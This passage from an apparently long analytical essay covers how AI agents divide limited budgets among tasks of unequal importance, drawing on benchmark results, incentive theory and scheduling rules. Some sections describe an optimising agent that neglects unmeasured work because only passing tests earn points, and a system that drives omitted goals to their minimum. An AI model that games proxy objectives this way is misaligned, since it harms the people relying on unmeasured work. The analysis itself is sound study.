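| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

Claude Sonnet and Gemini exceeded the smallest budget on average. As the budget grew, Gemini's use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4% of these questions, none of which required it. Each model tried each question only once per budget, but the direction is consistent. A larger budget led the models to spend more on unnecessary work and hardly anything on work the task required.

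### Taking the decision away from the agent

If an agent is poor at deciding when to stop or switch, a separate controller could decide for it. Ramp tried using another model as the controller. When the coding agent reached its limit, the controller was given the task and a summary of the agent's work, and approved or refused more tokens. Approving scored 1 if the agent then succeeded and 0 if it failed, while refusing always scored ½. The controller should therefore approve whenever the chance of success is above one half.

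Ramp tested six controllers on 100 stalled runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. It also added a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was either right or wrong. The table shows how often each controller made the better choice.

| Controller | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 84% | 20% |
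| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 90% | 34% |

Without advice, four of the six did little or no better than a coin toss. Ramp writes that these four approved almost every request, but its own figures imply that they approved only 53% to 59%. They were less biased towards approval than Ramp suggests, and their main difficulty was telling promising runs from hopeless ones.

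When Ramp gave the controllers the chance of success for each task, all six chose correctly every time. They could do the arithmetic but couldn't estimate the probabilities it required. When given a wrong recommendation, five of the six followed it most of the time, which suggests that supplied probabilities need to come from a reliable source.

The models in *BAGEN* did give some useful signals about whether they would succeed. The researchers calculated that automatically ending each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent with several tasks could have used the saved tokens on another one.

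Wang and colleagues instead tried to change how agents moved between problems. Under their first rule, an agent had to spend one command on every problem before it could spend a second on any. The second rule added that, after trying every problem, the agent could recheck an unchanged answer only once. They tested both rules on three models with tools and the 20% budget. The scores are again out of six.

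| Model and subject | Agent's own choice | One command each first | Also limiting rechecks | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, puzzles | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| GLM-5.2, programming | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
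| GLM-5.2, puzzles | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Hy-3, mathematics | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| Hy-3, programming | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| Hy-3, puzzles | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

At least one rule helped in six of the nine rows. Both rules helped all three models with programming but had mixed effects on mathematics and puzzles. In one programming contest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had seven commands for six problems. Without a rule, it used six commands on the first two problems, skipped the next three and solved two in total. Under the second rule, it tried all six and solved four.

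Wang and colleagues suggest that programming benefits because compiling and testing a program shows whether more work is likely to help, while a quick look at a mathematics problem shows much less. Budget size may also matter, since the three models had seven or eight commands for programming but only two or three for the other subjects. With two commands, the first rule can only force the agent to use them on different problems.

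A rule can also make an agent leave a problem without ensuring that it returns. In a run with a larger budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to arrange 68 letters into a palindrome, and its first attempt used only 65. It noted the fault, and the rule then made it try the remaining problems. Afterwards, it had one command left and was free to return to the palindrome, but it submitted the faulty version without using that command.

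In a third approach, the model makes estimates and a program divides the budget. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studied a chain of agents that tackles a coding problem in phases. In one version, a language model split the money among the phases. In the other, it only estimated how much each phase would gain from extra money, and a program calculated the split with the equal-marginal-gain rule. With half the money the chain would otherwise have spent, the model's own split kept 88.1% of the quality and the calculated one kept 94.4%. The estimates evidently contained information that the model didn't fully use when it chose the split itself.

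### A budget that really was split evenly

Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, tried to improve the harness of a small model that carries out tasks in a simulated household. The harness here was the model's written instructions, which had four parts covering its role, its strategy, the format of its commands and how it should correct itself. An automatic search for better instructions divided its 64 trial runs evenly, giving each part 16.

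Testing and accepting a single change took about 16 runs, so the search accepted nothing and left all four parts blank. The model then succeeded on 65.7% of 134 test tasks, compared with 64.2% for the original version, a difference of two tasks. When the researchers put 32 runs into the self-correction part alone, success rose to 76.1%. The useful new rules were simple, such as not repeating an action that had achieved nothing. The other three parts brought no reliable improvement, even with 32 runs each.

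This study is small and its provenance needs checking, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Blank instructions should have left the model's behaviour unchanged, yet the two scores differ slightly. Putting all 64 runs into self-correction gave 72.4%, which was lower than with 32 runs and not a statistically reliable improvement. In a larger trial, each part got 30 runs, which should have been enough to accept a change, but the even split still did no better than the original version. The researchers learned which part was worth improving only by searching all four separately, which took 128 runs, twice the budget they were dividing.

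The researchers in that study also set the even split themselves, rather than letting a language model choose it. When models made the choice in R³-Bench, their effort tended to follow the order in which problems arrived and, within a problem, the latest error. Models spread their effort evenly only occasionally, if at all. In programming, agents scored higher under a rule that made them spread their commands more evenly than they had chosen to.

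The value-blindness argument describes an agent that counts all tasks equally and passes as many as it can. These models often fell short of that standard too, since dividing the same budget differently would probably have earned them more passes. DeepSeek-Chat spent ten commands on one of six problems that were all worth the same, which missing task weights can't explain.

An agent like this could still fail the weight-swap test. It might use most of a tight budget on whichever ticket the company listed first, whether that was the typo or the migration. Swapping the order of the tickets could then shift more effort than swapping their importance, but none of these experiments tested this by varying importance.

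## Where importance weights can come from

Every problem in those experiments was worth one point, so the agents didn't need information about relative importance. An agent with a typo and a migration to fix does need it, and the response curves don't contain it. People have to supply it, and they can do so by attaching a label or a price to each ticket, writing down general principles, leaving a record of past choices for the agent to learn from, or answering the agent's questions.

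### Labels and rankings

The simplest method is a priority label. Whoever files the ticket marks it "low" or "urgent", and the agent reads the label along with the text. Models can predict a good deal about a task's consequences from its text, so a label is most useful when it reflects something the text leaves out, such as that the database is a disposable copy.

A priority label has to become a number before an agent can use it to divide a budget, and three or four levels can't express a ratio of 100 to 1. The label "urgent" also mixes importance with deadlines. The more serious problem is that people have a reason to exaggerate the importance of their own work to get it done.

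The four tasks from earlier have true weights of 100, 10, 1 and 1, and share a budget of 16 units and the response curve 1 − exp(−*e*/4). Suppose a different department owns each task and chooses its label, and the agent divides its effort optimally according to the labels. With honest labels, the third task gets nothing. If its owner labels it 100, its chance of success rises from zero to 86%. The second task then loses all its effort, so its owner has a reason to inflate its label too.

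| Tasks marked 100 | Effort on each task | Company's true score |
|---|---|---|
| First only (honest labels) | 12.6, 3.4, 0, 0 | 101.4 |
| First and third | 8, 0, 8, 0 | 87.3 |
| First, second and third | 5.3, 5.3, 5.3, 0 | 81.7 |
| All four | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 70.8 |

Once everyone in the company marks their work as top priority, the agent goes back to splitting its effort evenly, because the labels no longer distinguish more important work from less important work. The agent isn't value-blind, since it would shift its effort at once if the labels changed.

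A ranking limits this kind of inflation because only one task can be first, but it doesn't show how much more one task matters than the next. The departments would still disagree about the order, so someone with authority over all of them has to set it. The company could instead limit how often departments can use the top label, or make them pay for priority, as in an auction.

### Prices

Importance weights expressed in money show how much more one task matters than another, as well as which matters more. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) priced each of 100 office jobs, such as reformatting a report or working out a payroll. The jobs took people 2.32 hours on average, and the average price was $6.86.

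About a fifth of the prices came from practitioners who had outsourced similar work. For the rest, three experts each made an estimate, and the researchers dropped the highest or lowest if it was at least twice as far from the middle estimate as the other was. If the experts said $4, $5 and $9, the researchers would drop the $9 and average the other two to get $4.50.

They then scored five models in three ways. The first column of figures counts every job equally, the second weights each job by the hours a person needed, and the third weights it by price. The number in brackets is the model's rank.

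| Model | Equal weights | Weighted by hours | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 (1) | 30.13 (4) | 93.51 (3) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 (2) | 34.73 (1) | 106.50 (1) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 (3) | 31.29 (2) | 95.96 (2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 (4) | 27.14 (5) | 79.33 (4) |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 (5) | 30.81 (3) | 76.97 (5) |

GLM-5.2 ranks first when all jobs count equally and third when more expensive jobs count for more. The top three models were within a point of each other under equal weights, so small changes in their scores were enough to reorder them. The weighting also lowers every model's share of the available marks. For example, Qwen3.7-Plus earned 17.5% of the marks under equal weights but 15.5% of the roughly $686 that all the jobs were worth, so it did somewhat worse on the expensive jobs.

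These prices changed the models' ranking but not their behaviour. The prompt contained the instructions, the file types and some technical rules, but no price. As with Chollet's task values, only the evaluator had the weights. Adding the price to each prompt would be an easy way to test whether the models use it.

These prices are also doubtful measures of importance. The experts based their estimates on the occupation, the complexity of the job and typical pay, so the prices roughly reflect what it costs to hire someone. A company that pays $5 for a job presumably expects to gain at least that much, but the gain could be $5 or $50,000. For example, a one-line correction to the migration script would cost little to buy, even though a mistake in it would be very expensive.

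The scoring hides large losses too. Zhou and colleagues deduct marks when an agent damages something it should have left alone, but a job's score can't fall below zero. An agent that ruins the payroll file therefore scores the same as one that hands in nothing.

### Written principles

A developer can also write down general principles and train a model to follow them, or include them in the model's instructions. In its Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to work out which actions depend on the model's assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. To guard against mistakes in carrying out a task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, OpenAI recommends precautions such as limiting the side effects of the model's actions and expressing uncertainty.

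OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of the Model Spec as a "chain of command", which decides which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. An agent is also expected to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

These principles would lead a model to take more care before deleting customer records than before changing a word in a log, but they don't determine how it should divide its budget between tasks. If the same user files both tickets, the instructions don't conflict, so the chain of command doesn't rank them. Limiting side effects applies to what the agent might break, but the company may also suffer badly if the migration never gets finished.

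General principles must be combined with facts about the particular project. For example, "take most care where failure would do most harm" applies equally to a hobby project and an industrial control system, but it picks out different tasks in each, as He and colleagues' severity scores showed.

### Weights learned from choices

People often find it easier to choose between two options than to say how much each consideration matters, so an algorithm can try to recover the weights from their choices. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses people's judgements about which of two courses of action is better. Inverse reinforcement learning uses their behaviour, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been the best available.

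Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two. They first learn how well each option serves each value, such as efficiency or sustainability, and then learn how heavily a particular person weights those values. They illustrate the idea with a driver who has two possible routes:

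| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By the motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The efficiency figure is the trip's time and the sustainability figure reflects its fuel use, both with a minus sign because less is better. This driver cares twice as much about efficiency but still takes the slower motorway, because the fuel saved outweighs the extra time. An observer who assumed that people always follow their most important value would misjudge this driver.

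Now suppose the algorithm is given only the fact that the driver took the motorway. Compared with the city, the motorway is worse by 0.3 on efficiency and better by 0.8 on sustainability. The driver's weight on efficiency must therefore be less than about 2.7 (0.8/0.3) times the weight on sustainability. The ratio could be 2, 1 or zero. If the same driver later takes a fast route that gains 0.3 on efficiency but loses 0.5 on sustainability, the ratio must be above about 1.7. More choices narrow the range, but only if they involve different trade-offs. In general, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

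The weights also depend on the units, so calling one thing "twice as important" as another means little unless one knows how each is measured. Converting the times from hours to minutes changes the totals to −218 for the city and −253.2 for the motorway, so the same weights of 2 and 1 now favour the city.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the relevant values are known in advance, that everyone understands them in the same way, and that people choose rationally according to a weighted sum. They tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice in a road network. Real records are less consistent. An algorithm that learned from how quickly the maintainers in He and colleagues' data accepted fixes would estimate that they gave severity almost no weight, but if it learned from which fixes they copied into older versions, it would estimate that they gave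 severity a lot of weight.

### What an answer is worth

When the weights are missing, the agent can ask for them. In the earlier weight-swap example, one ticket matters fifty times as much as the other. Suppose the agent doesn't know which, and thinks both possibilities equally likely. Its best split of 200,000 tokens is then 50,000 for the log message and 150,000 for the migration, with an expected weighted score of 40.8. If it asks first, it can choose the best split for the answer it gets. It then scores either 35.9 or 48.9, which raises the expected score to 42.4.

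The answer is therefore worth 1.6, on a scale where a guaranteed fix to the less important ticket is worth 1. If the agent is already 90% sure that the migration is more important, the answer is worth only about 0.3, because it will probably not change the plan. An agent should ask when the value of the answer outweighs the harm of interrupting.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study the price of asking when several agents share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. It can search old records, which may not contain the answer, or it can ask. Meanwhile it can carry on with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. In each period, the person is available with probability *a* and can answer at most one question. The aim is to minimise

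Σ (delay weight × periods until the task is finished) + cost of searches + cost of interruptions + cost of answers

The delay weight, *w*, measures how bad each period of delay is on that task. A question burdens the person once by interrupting them when it arrives, and again, by η, when they answer it. If the agent finds the information before they answer, it can withdraw the question and spare them the second burden.

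Once an agent has asked and has nothing else to do, it should keep searching while the person is away if

chance that the next search succeeds × (η + *w*/*a*) > cost of a search

The term *w*/*a* is the expected cost of waiting, because the person takes 1/*a* periods on average to become available. In one of their examples, *w* and η are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and a search costs 0.1. A successful search then saves 3, so another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above about 3%. Here, that means giving up after five failures.

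The agent should wait longer before asking when the penalty for interrupting is higher. With the same figures, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can give an agent reason to ask a person sooner. Searching for an answer takes time away from that work, whereas the agent can keep working while it waits for a reply. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search first. In one case, adding a single unit of other work raised the chance that the person would have to answer from 50% to 75%. So an agent that asks more questions isn't necessarily using its principal's attention badly.

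### Which question the person should answer first

Wang and colleagues prove that if each waiting question is scored on its own task alone and the highest-scoring one is answered first, no scoring rule is right for every set of tasks. Their example has three tasks and no other work left. The person is always available, a search carries a penalty of 0.01, and asking and answering together carry a penalty of 0.1. One search shows whether the records contain the answer.

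| Task | Delay weight | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

The first case has only A and B. If the person answers A first while B searches, the first period costs 5 for the delay to both tasks, plus 0.11 for the question and the search. There is then a 90% chance that B still needs an answer, which costs another 1.1, so the expected total is 6.10. If the person answers B first while A searches, the first period costs the same, but there is then a 25% chance that A still needs an answer, which costs another 4.1. That expected total is 6.135, so the person should answer A first.

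Now add C, which only the person can resolve:

| Tasks waiting | Expected cost if A is first | Expected cost if B is first | Expected cost if C is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

The person should now answer B first, because A will then probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and B and C will both have to wait for the person.

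A and B are the same in both cases, so a score calculated from each task alone cannot put A above B in the first and B above A in the second, as it would have to.

Fixed scores fail when tasks differ in how likely they are to succeed without help. But if no search can succeed and no other work remains, answering questions in order of their delay weights is best. Even when fixed scores fail, they may fail only slightly. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that ignored how questions delay one another did 1.24% worse than the best policy on average and 21% worse in the worst case. A policy of always asking and never searching did 31% worse on average.

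Wang and colleagues propose adding a penalty for every pair of tasks, equal to the extra loss from sharing one person between them. When both tasks require asking the person and neither has other work, this penalty is the smaller of the two delay weights divided by *a*, the fraction of time the person is available. With weights of 4 and 1 and a person available half the time, the penalty is 2. The resulting policy's loss was 0.07% higher than the best policy's on average, and 1.87% higher at worst.

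They also tried it with real language-model agents, which chose suppliers for four purchases at a time. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, pricing attention reduced costs by an average of 11.2% compared with ignoring congestion, but the trial covered only ten sets of purchases and the results varied widely. All the purchases had the same delay weight, so the trial didn't test whether important questions got answered sooner. The model also assumes the delay weights are known. An agent needs a rough idea of how important its task is before it can tell whether asking about that importance justifies an interruption.

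### When part of the job can't be measured

Even a willing principal may be unable to put a number on everything that matters. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains what happens if the principal rewards the parts that are easy to measure. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would teach what the tests covered and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

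In their model, a builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and careful work, which the homeowner can't. The builder is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus, and cares only about the total hours, not how they are split between the two. The house is worth nothing to the homeowner if the builder takes no care.

Suppose the builder is willing to work ten hours, and the value of the work is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. With a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's request for five of each, which gives a value of 25. Now add a bonus for speed. Moving an hour from care to speed earns the builder more and takes no extra effort, so the builder spends every hour on speed. Even if the bonus persuades the builder to work twelve hours, the value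 is 0 × 12 = 0.

Any bonus for the measured work, however small, moves all the builder's effort to that work, so reducing the bonus doesn't solve the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this situation pays a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind taking financial risks.

The two tickets can have the same structure. If an optimising agent earns a point for each ticket whose tests pass, and no test checks whether every old record survived, it has no reason to use tokens on checking. The equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave the agent indifferent to how it divides its effort, so that an instruction, or a habit learned from human writing, can decide. But an AI agent may lack the builder's willingness to work without a reward, and a developer who stopped rewarding passes would lose a useful training signal.

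The result also depends on whether the two activities compete for attention. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured one can help both. A test that reads back a sample of migrated records might have this effect, since an agent that has written code to inspect the sample can inspect the rest with little extra work.

Where the activities do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating them. One worker should have strong incentives and do the jobs that are easy to measure, and another should do the rest. A company could let one agent earn points for closing tickets and assign the customer records to another agent that has its own budget and earns no such points.

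### Attributes left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a similar result for an AI system that optimises an incomplete objective. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and the principal always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them from all being high at once. The system's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps improving its score until it reaches the maximum.

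If the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it without affecting its score and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count. So the system couldn't have reached its highest score yet.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. With invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute, the system might pass through these states:

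| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective works well at first because revenue and engagement were too low, so a designer who checked only halfway through would have seen good results. After that, the system's score keeps rising while the total value falls below where it started.

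The main theorem is stronger. Under it, the principal's utility eventually falls below any given level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires compactness, which roughly means that, for any chosen level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this assumption is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attributes may not be able to fall far. In Neth's example, the total value is *x* + *y*, limited resources keep 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* at or below 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. A system that maximises only *x* ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, for a total of about 4.25. This is a loss if both attributes started at 3 (a total of 6) but a gain if both started at 2 (a total of 4), and the assumption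 holds in both cases. The assumption is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, and optimising the wrong thing can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth suggests a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and any possible state in which it reached its minimum would be worse than the present. If the condition holds and the system settles into its best state, the principal ends up worse off than at the start. A company can check this condition for its own tickets without much mathematics. The customer records are intact today, and no number of corrected typos would make up for losing them all.

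Both versions of the theorem concern the long run and don't indicate how soon the damage begins. They also concern attributes that are missing altogether. Neth points out that one can also go wrong by including every attribute but ignoring the weights, for example by maximising *x* + *y* when the true value is a weighted sum. An objective that counts every ticket alike makes this mistake, which the theorem doesn't cover.

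### Keeping an incomplete objective from doing harm

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes. If diversity and well-being stay at 7, any gain in revenue or engagement is a real gain. But the system must be able to identify those attributes, and the designers omitted them partly because they were hard to list or measure.

The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. The updates depend on each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much the principal gains from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that the increase uses. This is essentially the weighted marginal gain from the rule for dividing a budget. At each update, the principal gives the system an objective containing only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all other attributes constant.

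In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at the start, and diversity and well-being are the least. If the principal first picks revenue and diversity, the system moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 each. The principal then picks engagement and well-being, which also move to 5. The total value is now 20, the highest possible, and all four sensitivities are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this process leads to the best state whenever returns diminish and resource costs don't fall as an attribute grows.

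Neth replies that the principal would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and someone who could do that wouldn't need an incomplete objective. Neth more modestly suggests stopping the system as soon as things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better objective. For this, the principal only has to judge whether things are getting better or worse, but the system must allow people to stop it. Stopping doesn't guarantee any improvement, and it comes too late for a loss that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of the records.

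### When an incomplete list is worse than an even split

The same danger exists when a company forgets to supply a weight for one of its tasks. The table uses the same four tasks and 16 units of effort as before. The agent divides its effort perfectly according to the weights it receives, and treats the task with no weight as worth nothing.

| Weights the agent receives | Score if the true weights are 8, 4, 2, 2 | Score if the true weights are 100, 10, 1, 1 |
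|---|---|---|
| All four | 11.1 | 101.4 |
| All except one of the last two | 10.8 | 101.4 |
| All except the second | 9.5 | 98.2 |
| All except the first | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| None, so it splits its effort evenly | 10.1 | 70.8 |

Leaving a minor task off the list does little harm, and the agent still does better than with an even split. Leaving off the most important task does much more harm. With the more unequal weights, the company would have done almost seven times as well if it had given the agent no weights. This mistake is plausible because the most valuable thing a company has may also be the hardest to price, and people may leave it off because they can't agree on a number or because they think its importance is obvious.

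A default weight prevents much of the damage. Suppose the agent gives any unlisted task the average weight of the listed ones. When the first task is unlisted, the others have weights of 10, 1 and 1, so the agent gives it a weight of 4. That is far below its true weight of 100, but the task now gets 5.9 units of effort, and the company's score rises from 10.3 to 86.1. The default only helps with tasks the agent knows about, so the migration still gets no effort if nobody files a ticket for it.

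## Rules that turn importance weights into effort

Even if every ticket has the right weight, the company still needs a priority rule, a procedure that turns the weights into an order of work or a division of effort. The rule usually also needs other information, such as how long each task will take or how much extra effort would help, which can be harder to get than the weights. Several procedures that developers use to divide effort have no input for a weight.

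### Which task to do first

The simplest case is an agent that will finish everything eventually, so only the order matters. Say that each unfinished task costs the company its weight for every hour it waits. The aim is then to minimise the weighted sum of completion times,

Σ *wᵢCᵢ*

where *Cᵢ* is the hour at which the agent finishes task *i*. W. E. Smith solved this problem in 1956. The agent should divide each task's weight by the time it takes, then work from the highest ratio to the lowest.

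| Task | Weight | Hours | Weight per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Log message | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Help page | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Under Smith's rule, the agent finishes these tasks at hours 4, 5 and 7, and the sum is 40 + 5 + 7 = 52. If it does the shortest task first, it finishes the log message at hour 1, the help page at hour 3 and the migration at hour 7, and the sum is 1 + 3 + 70 = 74. An agent that gives every task the same weight will choose the second order, because with equal weights Smith's rule puts the shortest task first.

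Swapping two neighbouring tasks in any order shows why the rule works. If task *j* comes just before task *k*, the swap makes *k* finish earlier by the length of *j*, and *j* finish later by the length of *k*. This helps only if *wₖ* times the length of *j* exceeds *wⱼ* times the length of *k*, which means that *k* has the higher ratio of weight to length. Once no swap helps, the tasks are in Smith's order.

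Ranking tasks by importance alone can give the wrong order when the goal is to minimise the sum of each task's weight times its finishing time. If one task has a weight of 10 and takes 20 hours, and another has a weight of 6 and takes two hours, doing the more important one first gives a sum of 332, compared with 232 if it is done second.

### Where Smith's rule breaks down

The rule depends on knowing how long each task takes. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (2026) covers what happens when the estimates are wrong. In one of its constructions, the predicted ratios are all equal, so the rule allows any order. Some tasks then take much longer than predicted, and if the agent happens to start with those, it has chosen the reverse of the best order. For example, suppose two tasks each have a weight of 4 and a predicted length of 4 hours, but one actually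 takes 12 hours. The weighted sum of completion times is 112 if the agent starts with the slow task and 80 if it starts with the other.

Merely uncertain durations do less harm. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a project summary from Georgia Tech, covers a batch of jobs of uncertain length shared among several machines. Ordering the jobs by weight divided by *expected* time was nearly optimal. The same should be true for a company with several agents working at once, as long as its estimates are right on average.

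Tasks that depend on one another are a more serious problem. Suppose the migration needs a three-hour backup first. The backup has no importance of its own, so its ratio is zero and a naive agent would leave it until last, holding up the migration. If the agent instead treats the two as one job with a weight of 10 and a length of seven hours, the ratio is about 1.4, which puts the pair ahead of the log message. Grouping works for simple chains like this one. For arbitrary dependencies, the problem is NP-complete, as Goemans and Williamson (2000) note, so nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. A fast method does exist for some patterns, including those built by repeatedly putting groups of jobs one after another or side by side.

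New tickets also arrive while the agent is working. *The Power of α-Points in Preemptive Single Machine Scheduling* (Schulz and Skutella, 1999) describes a natural extension of the rule, which interrupts the current job whenever one with a higher ratio arrives. This version of the problem is also hard to solve exactly, and the extension can produce a worse schedule than finishing the current job first. Say the agent is half an hour from finishing the four-hour migration when a one-hour task with a weight of 3 arrives. The agent switches because the new task's ratio of 3 is higher than the migration's 2.5. The new task finishes half an hour sooner, which reduces the total weighted delay by 1.5, but the migration finishes an hour later, which increases it by 10.

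The textbook *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) devotes a chapter to Smith's rule and extensions of this kind. But all of them assume that the agent will eventually get to every task. If it has only four hours and must choose between the migration and that one-hour task, the rule puts the shorter one first. The three hours left are too few for the migration, so the company gains 3 when it could have gained 10. When the budget won't cover every task, the agent needs a rule for dividing its effort, not just for ordering the tasks.

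### Where to send extra computation

He and colleagues propose such a rule. Each task can go to a cheap level of computation or a premium one, and the aim is to minimise the expected harm from failures:

Σ *w* × (1 − chance of success)

Upgrading a task from the lower effort level to the higher one raises its chance of success by Δ, which reduces the expected harm by *w*Δ. If every upgrade takes the same extra effort, the best plan is to upgrade the tasks with the largest *w*Δ until the budget runs out. This is the equal-marginal-gain rule applied to effort that comes in one large step.

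Δ is hard to estimate before doing the work. He and colleagues asked two models to read each problem report and forecast how often a basic agent and a much stronger one would succeed. The forecasts correlated somewhat with the actual success rates (up to 0.39). But the difference between the two forecasts, which is the estimate of Δ, had almost no correlation with the actual difference (between −0.07 and +0.05). A statistical model trained on the text of the reports did little better.

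So the version that a company could use ranks tasks by *w* alone. This is reasonable if an agent has no idea which tasks would gain most, because its best guess for each is then the average gain, and multiplying every weight by the same average leaves the ranking unchanged. Importance and gain were also nearly unrelated in these data (+0.09), so ranking by weight didn't systematically pick tasks that extra computation couldn't help.

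To test the rule, He and colleagues used the recorded results of 16 public systems on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. They treated the four weakest systems as the cheap level and the four strongest as the premium level. Each selection method could upgrade 75 tasks to the premium level. The weighted loss in the table is the sum above, with weights of 0, 1 and 2 for the three consequence classes.

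| How the 75 tasks were chosen | Success on the highest class | Success on all tasks | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest first, from recorded results | 6.8% | 5.4% | 268.3 |
| Hardest first, as predicted from the text | 29.0% | 18.1% | 224.0 |
| At random | 19.4% | 18.0% | 231.2 |
| Most important first, as predicted by Claude | 36.9% | 17.4% | 220.5 |
| Most important first, as predicted by Qwen | 51.1% | 18.4% | 209.8 |
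| Most important first, judged with the correct patch | 58.5% | 18.7% | 205.8 |
| Qwen's weight × recorded gain | 50.6% | 27.4% | 186.0 |

Ranking by Qwen's predictions raised success on the most serious tasks to 51.1%, compared with 19.4% for random choice and 29.0% for predicted difficulty. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that success on the other tasks fell from about 18% under random choice to about 13%.

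He and colleagues report that the rule reduced weighted loss by 21.8% compared with upgrading the tasks that turned out hardest. That is a weak baseline, since all 1,000 of their random draws did better. The reduction is about 9% compared with random choice and about 6% compared with choosing by predicted difficulty. These figures use weights of 0, 1 and 2, which make a ruined database only twice as bad as an ordinary bug. With weights of 0, 1 and 5, the reduction compared with random choice is about 19%.

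The last row shows how much a scheduler loses by not knowing Δ. Multiplying weight by the recorded gain saved no more of the serious tasks, but it stopped wasting upgrades on tasks that nothing could save, and overall success rose by nine points. No scheduler could have applied this rule in advance, because the rule uses the results of the runs being scheduled. He and colleagues estimate that using those results inflates the improvement by six or seven percentage points.

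### The same test with one model

In that experiment, upgrading a task meant sending it to a stronger system, so the gain came from both ability and effort. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a single agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 127 tasks. Under each rule, the selected tasks got eight attempts each and the rest got one.

Giving the extra attempts to the hardest tasks resulted in a weighted loss of 102.0, compared with 91.9 when they were assigned at random and 83.0 when they were assigned by predicted importance. Using both predicted importance and the recorded gain reduced the loss to 77.0. The rules ranked in the same order as before, and predicted importance again beat random choice by about 10%. When a stricter model judged the attempts, the advantage of predicted importance over the hardest-first rule shrank from 18.6% to 8.7%.

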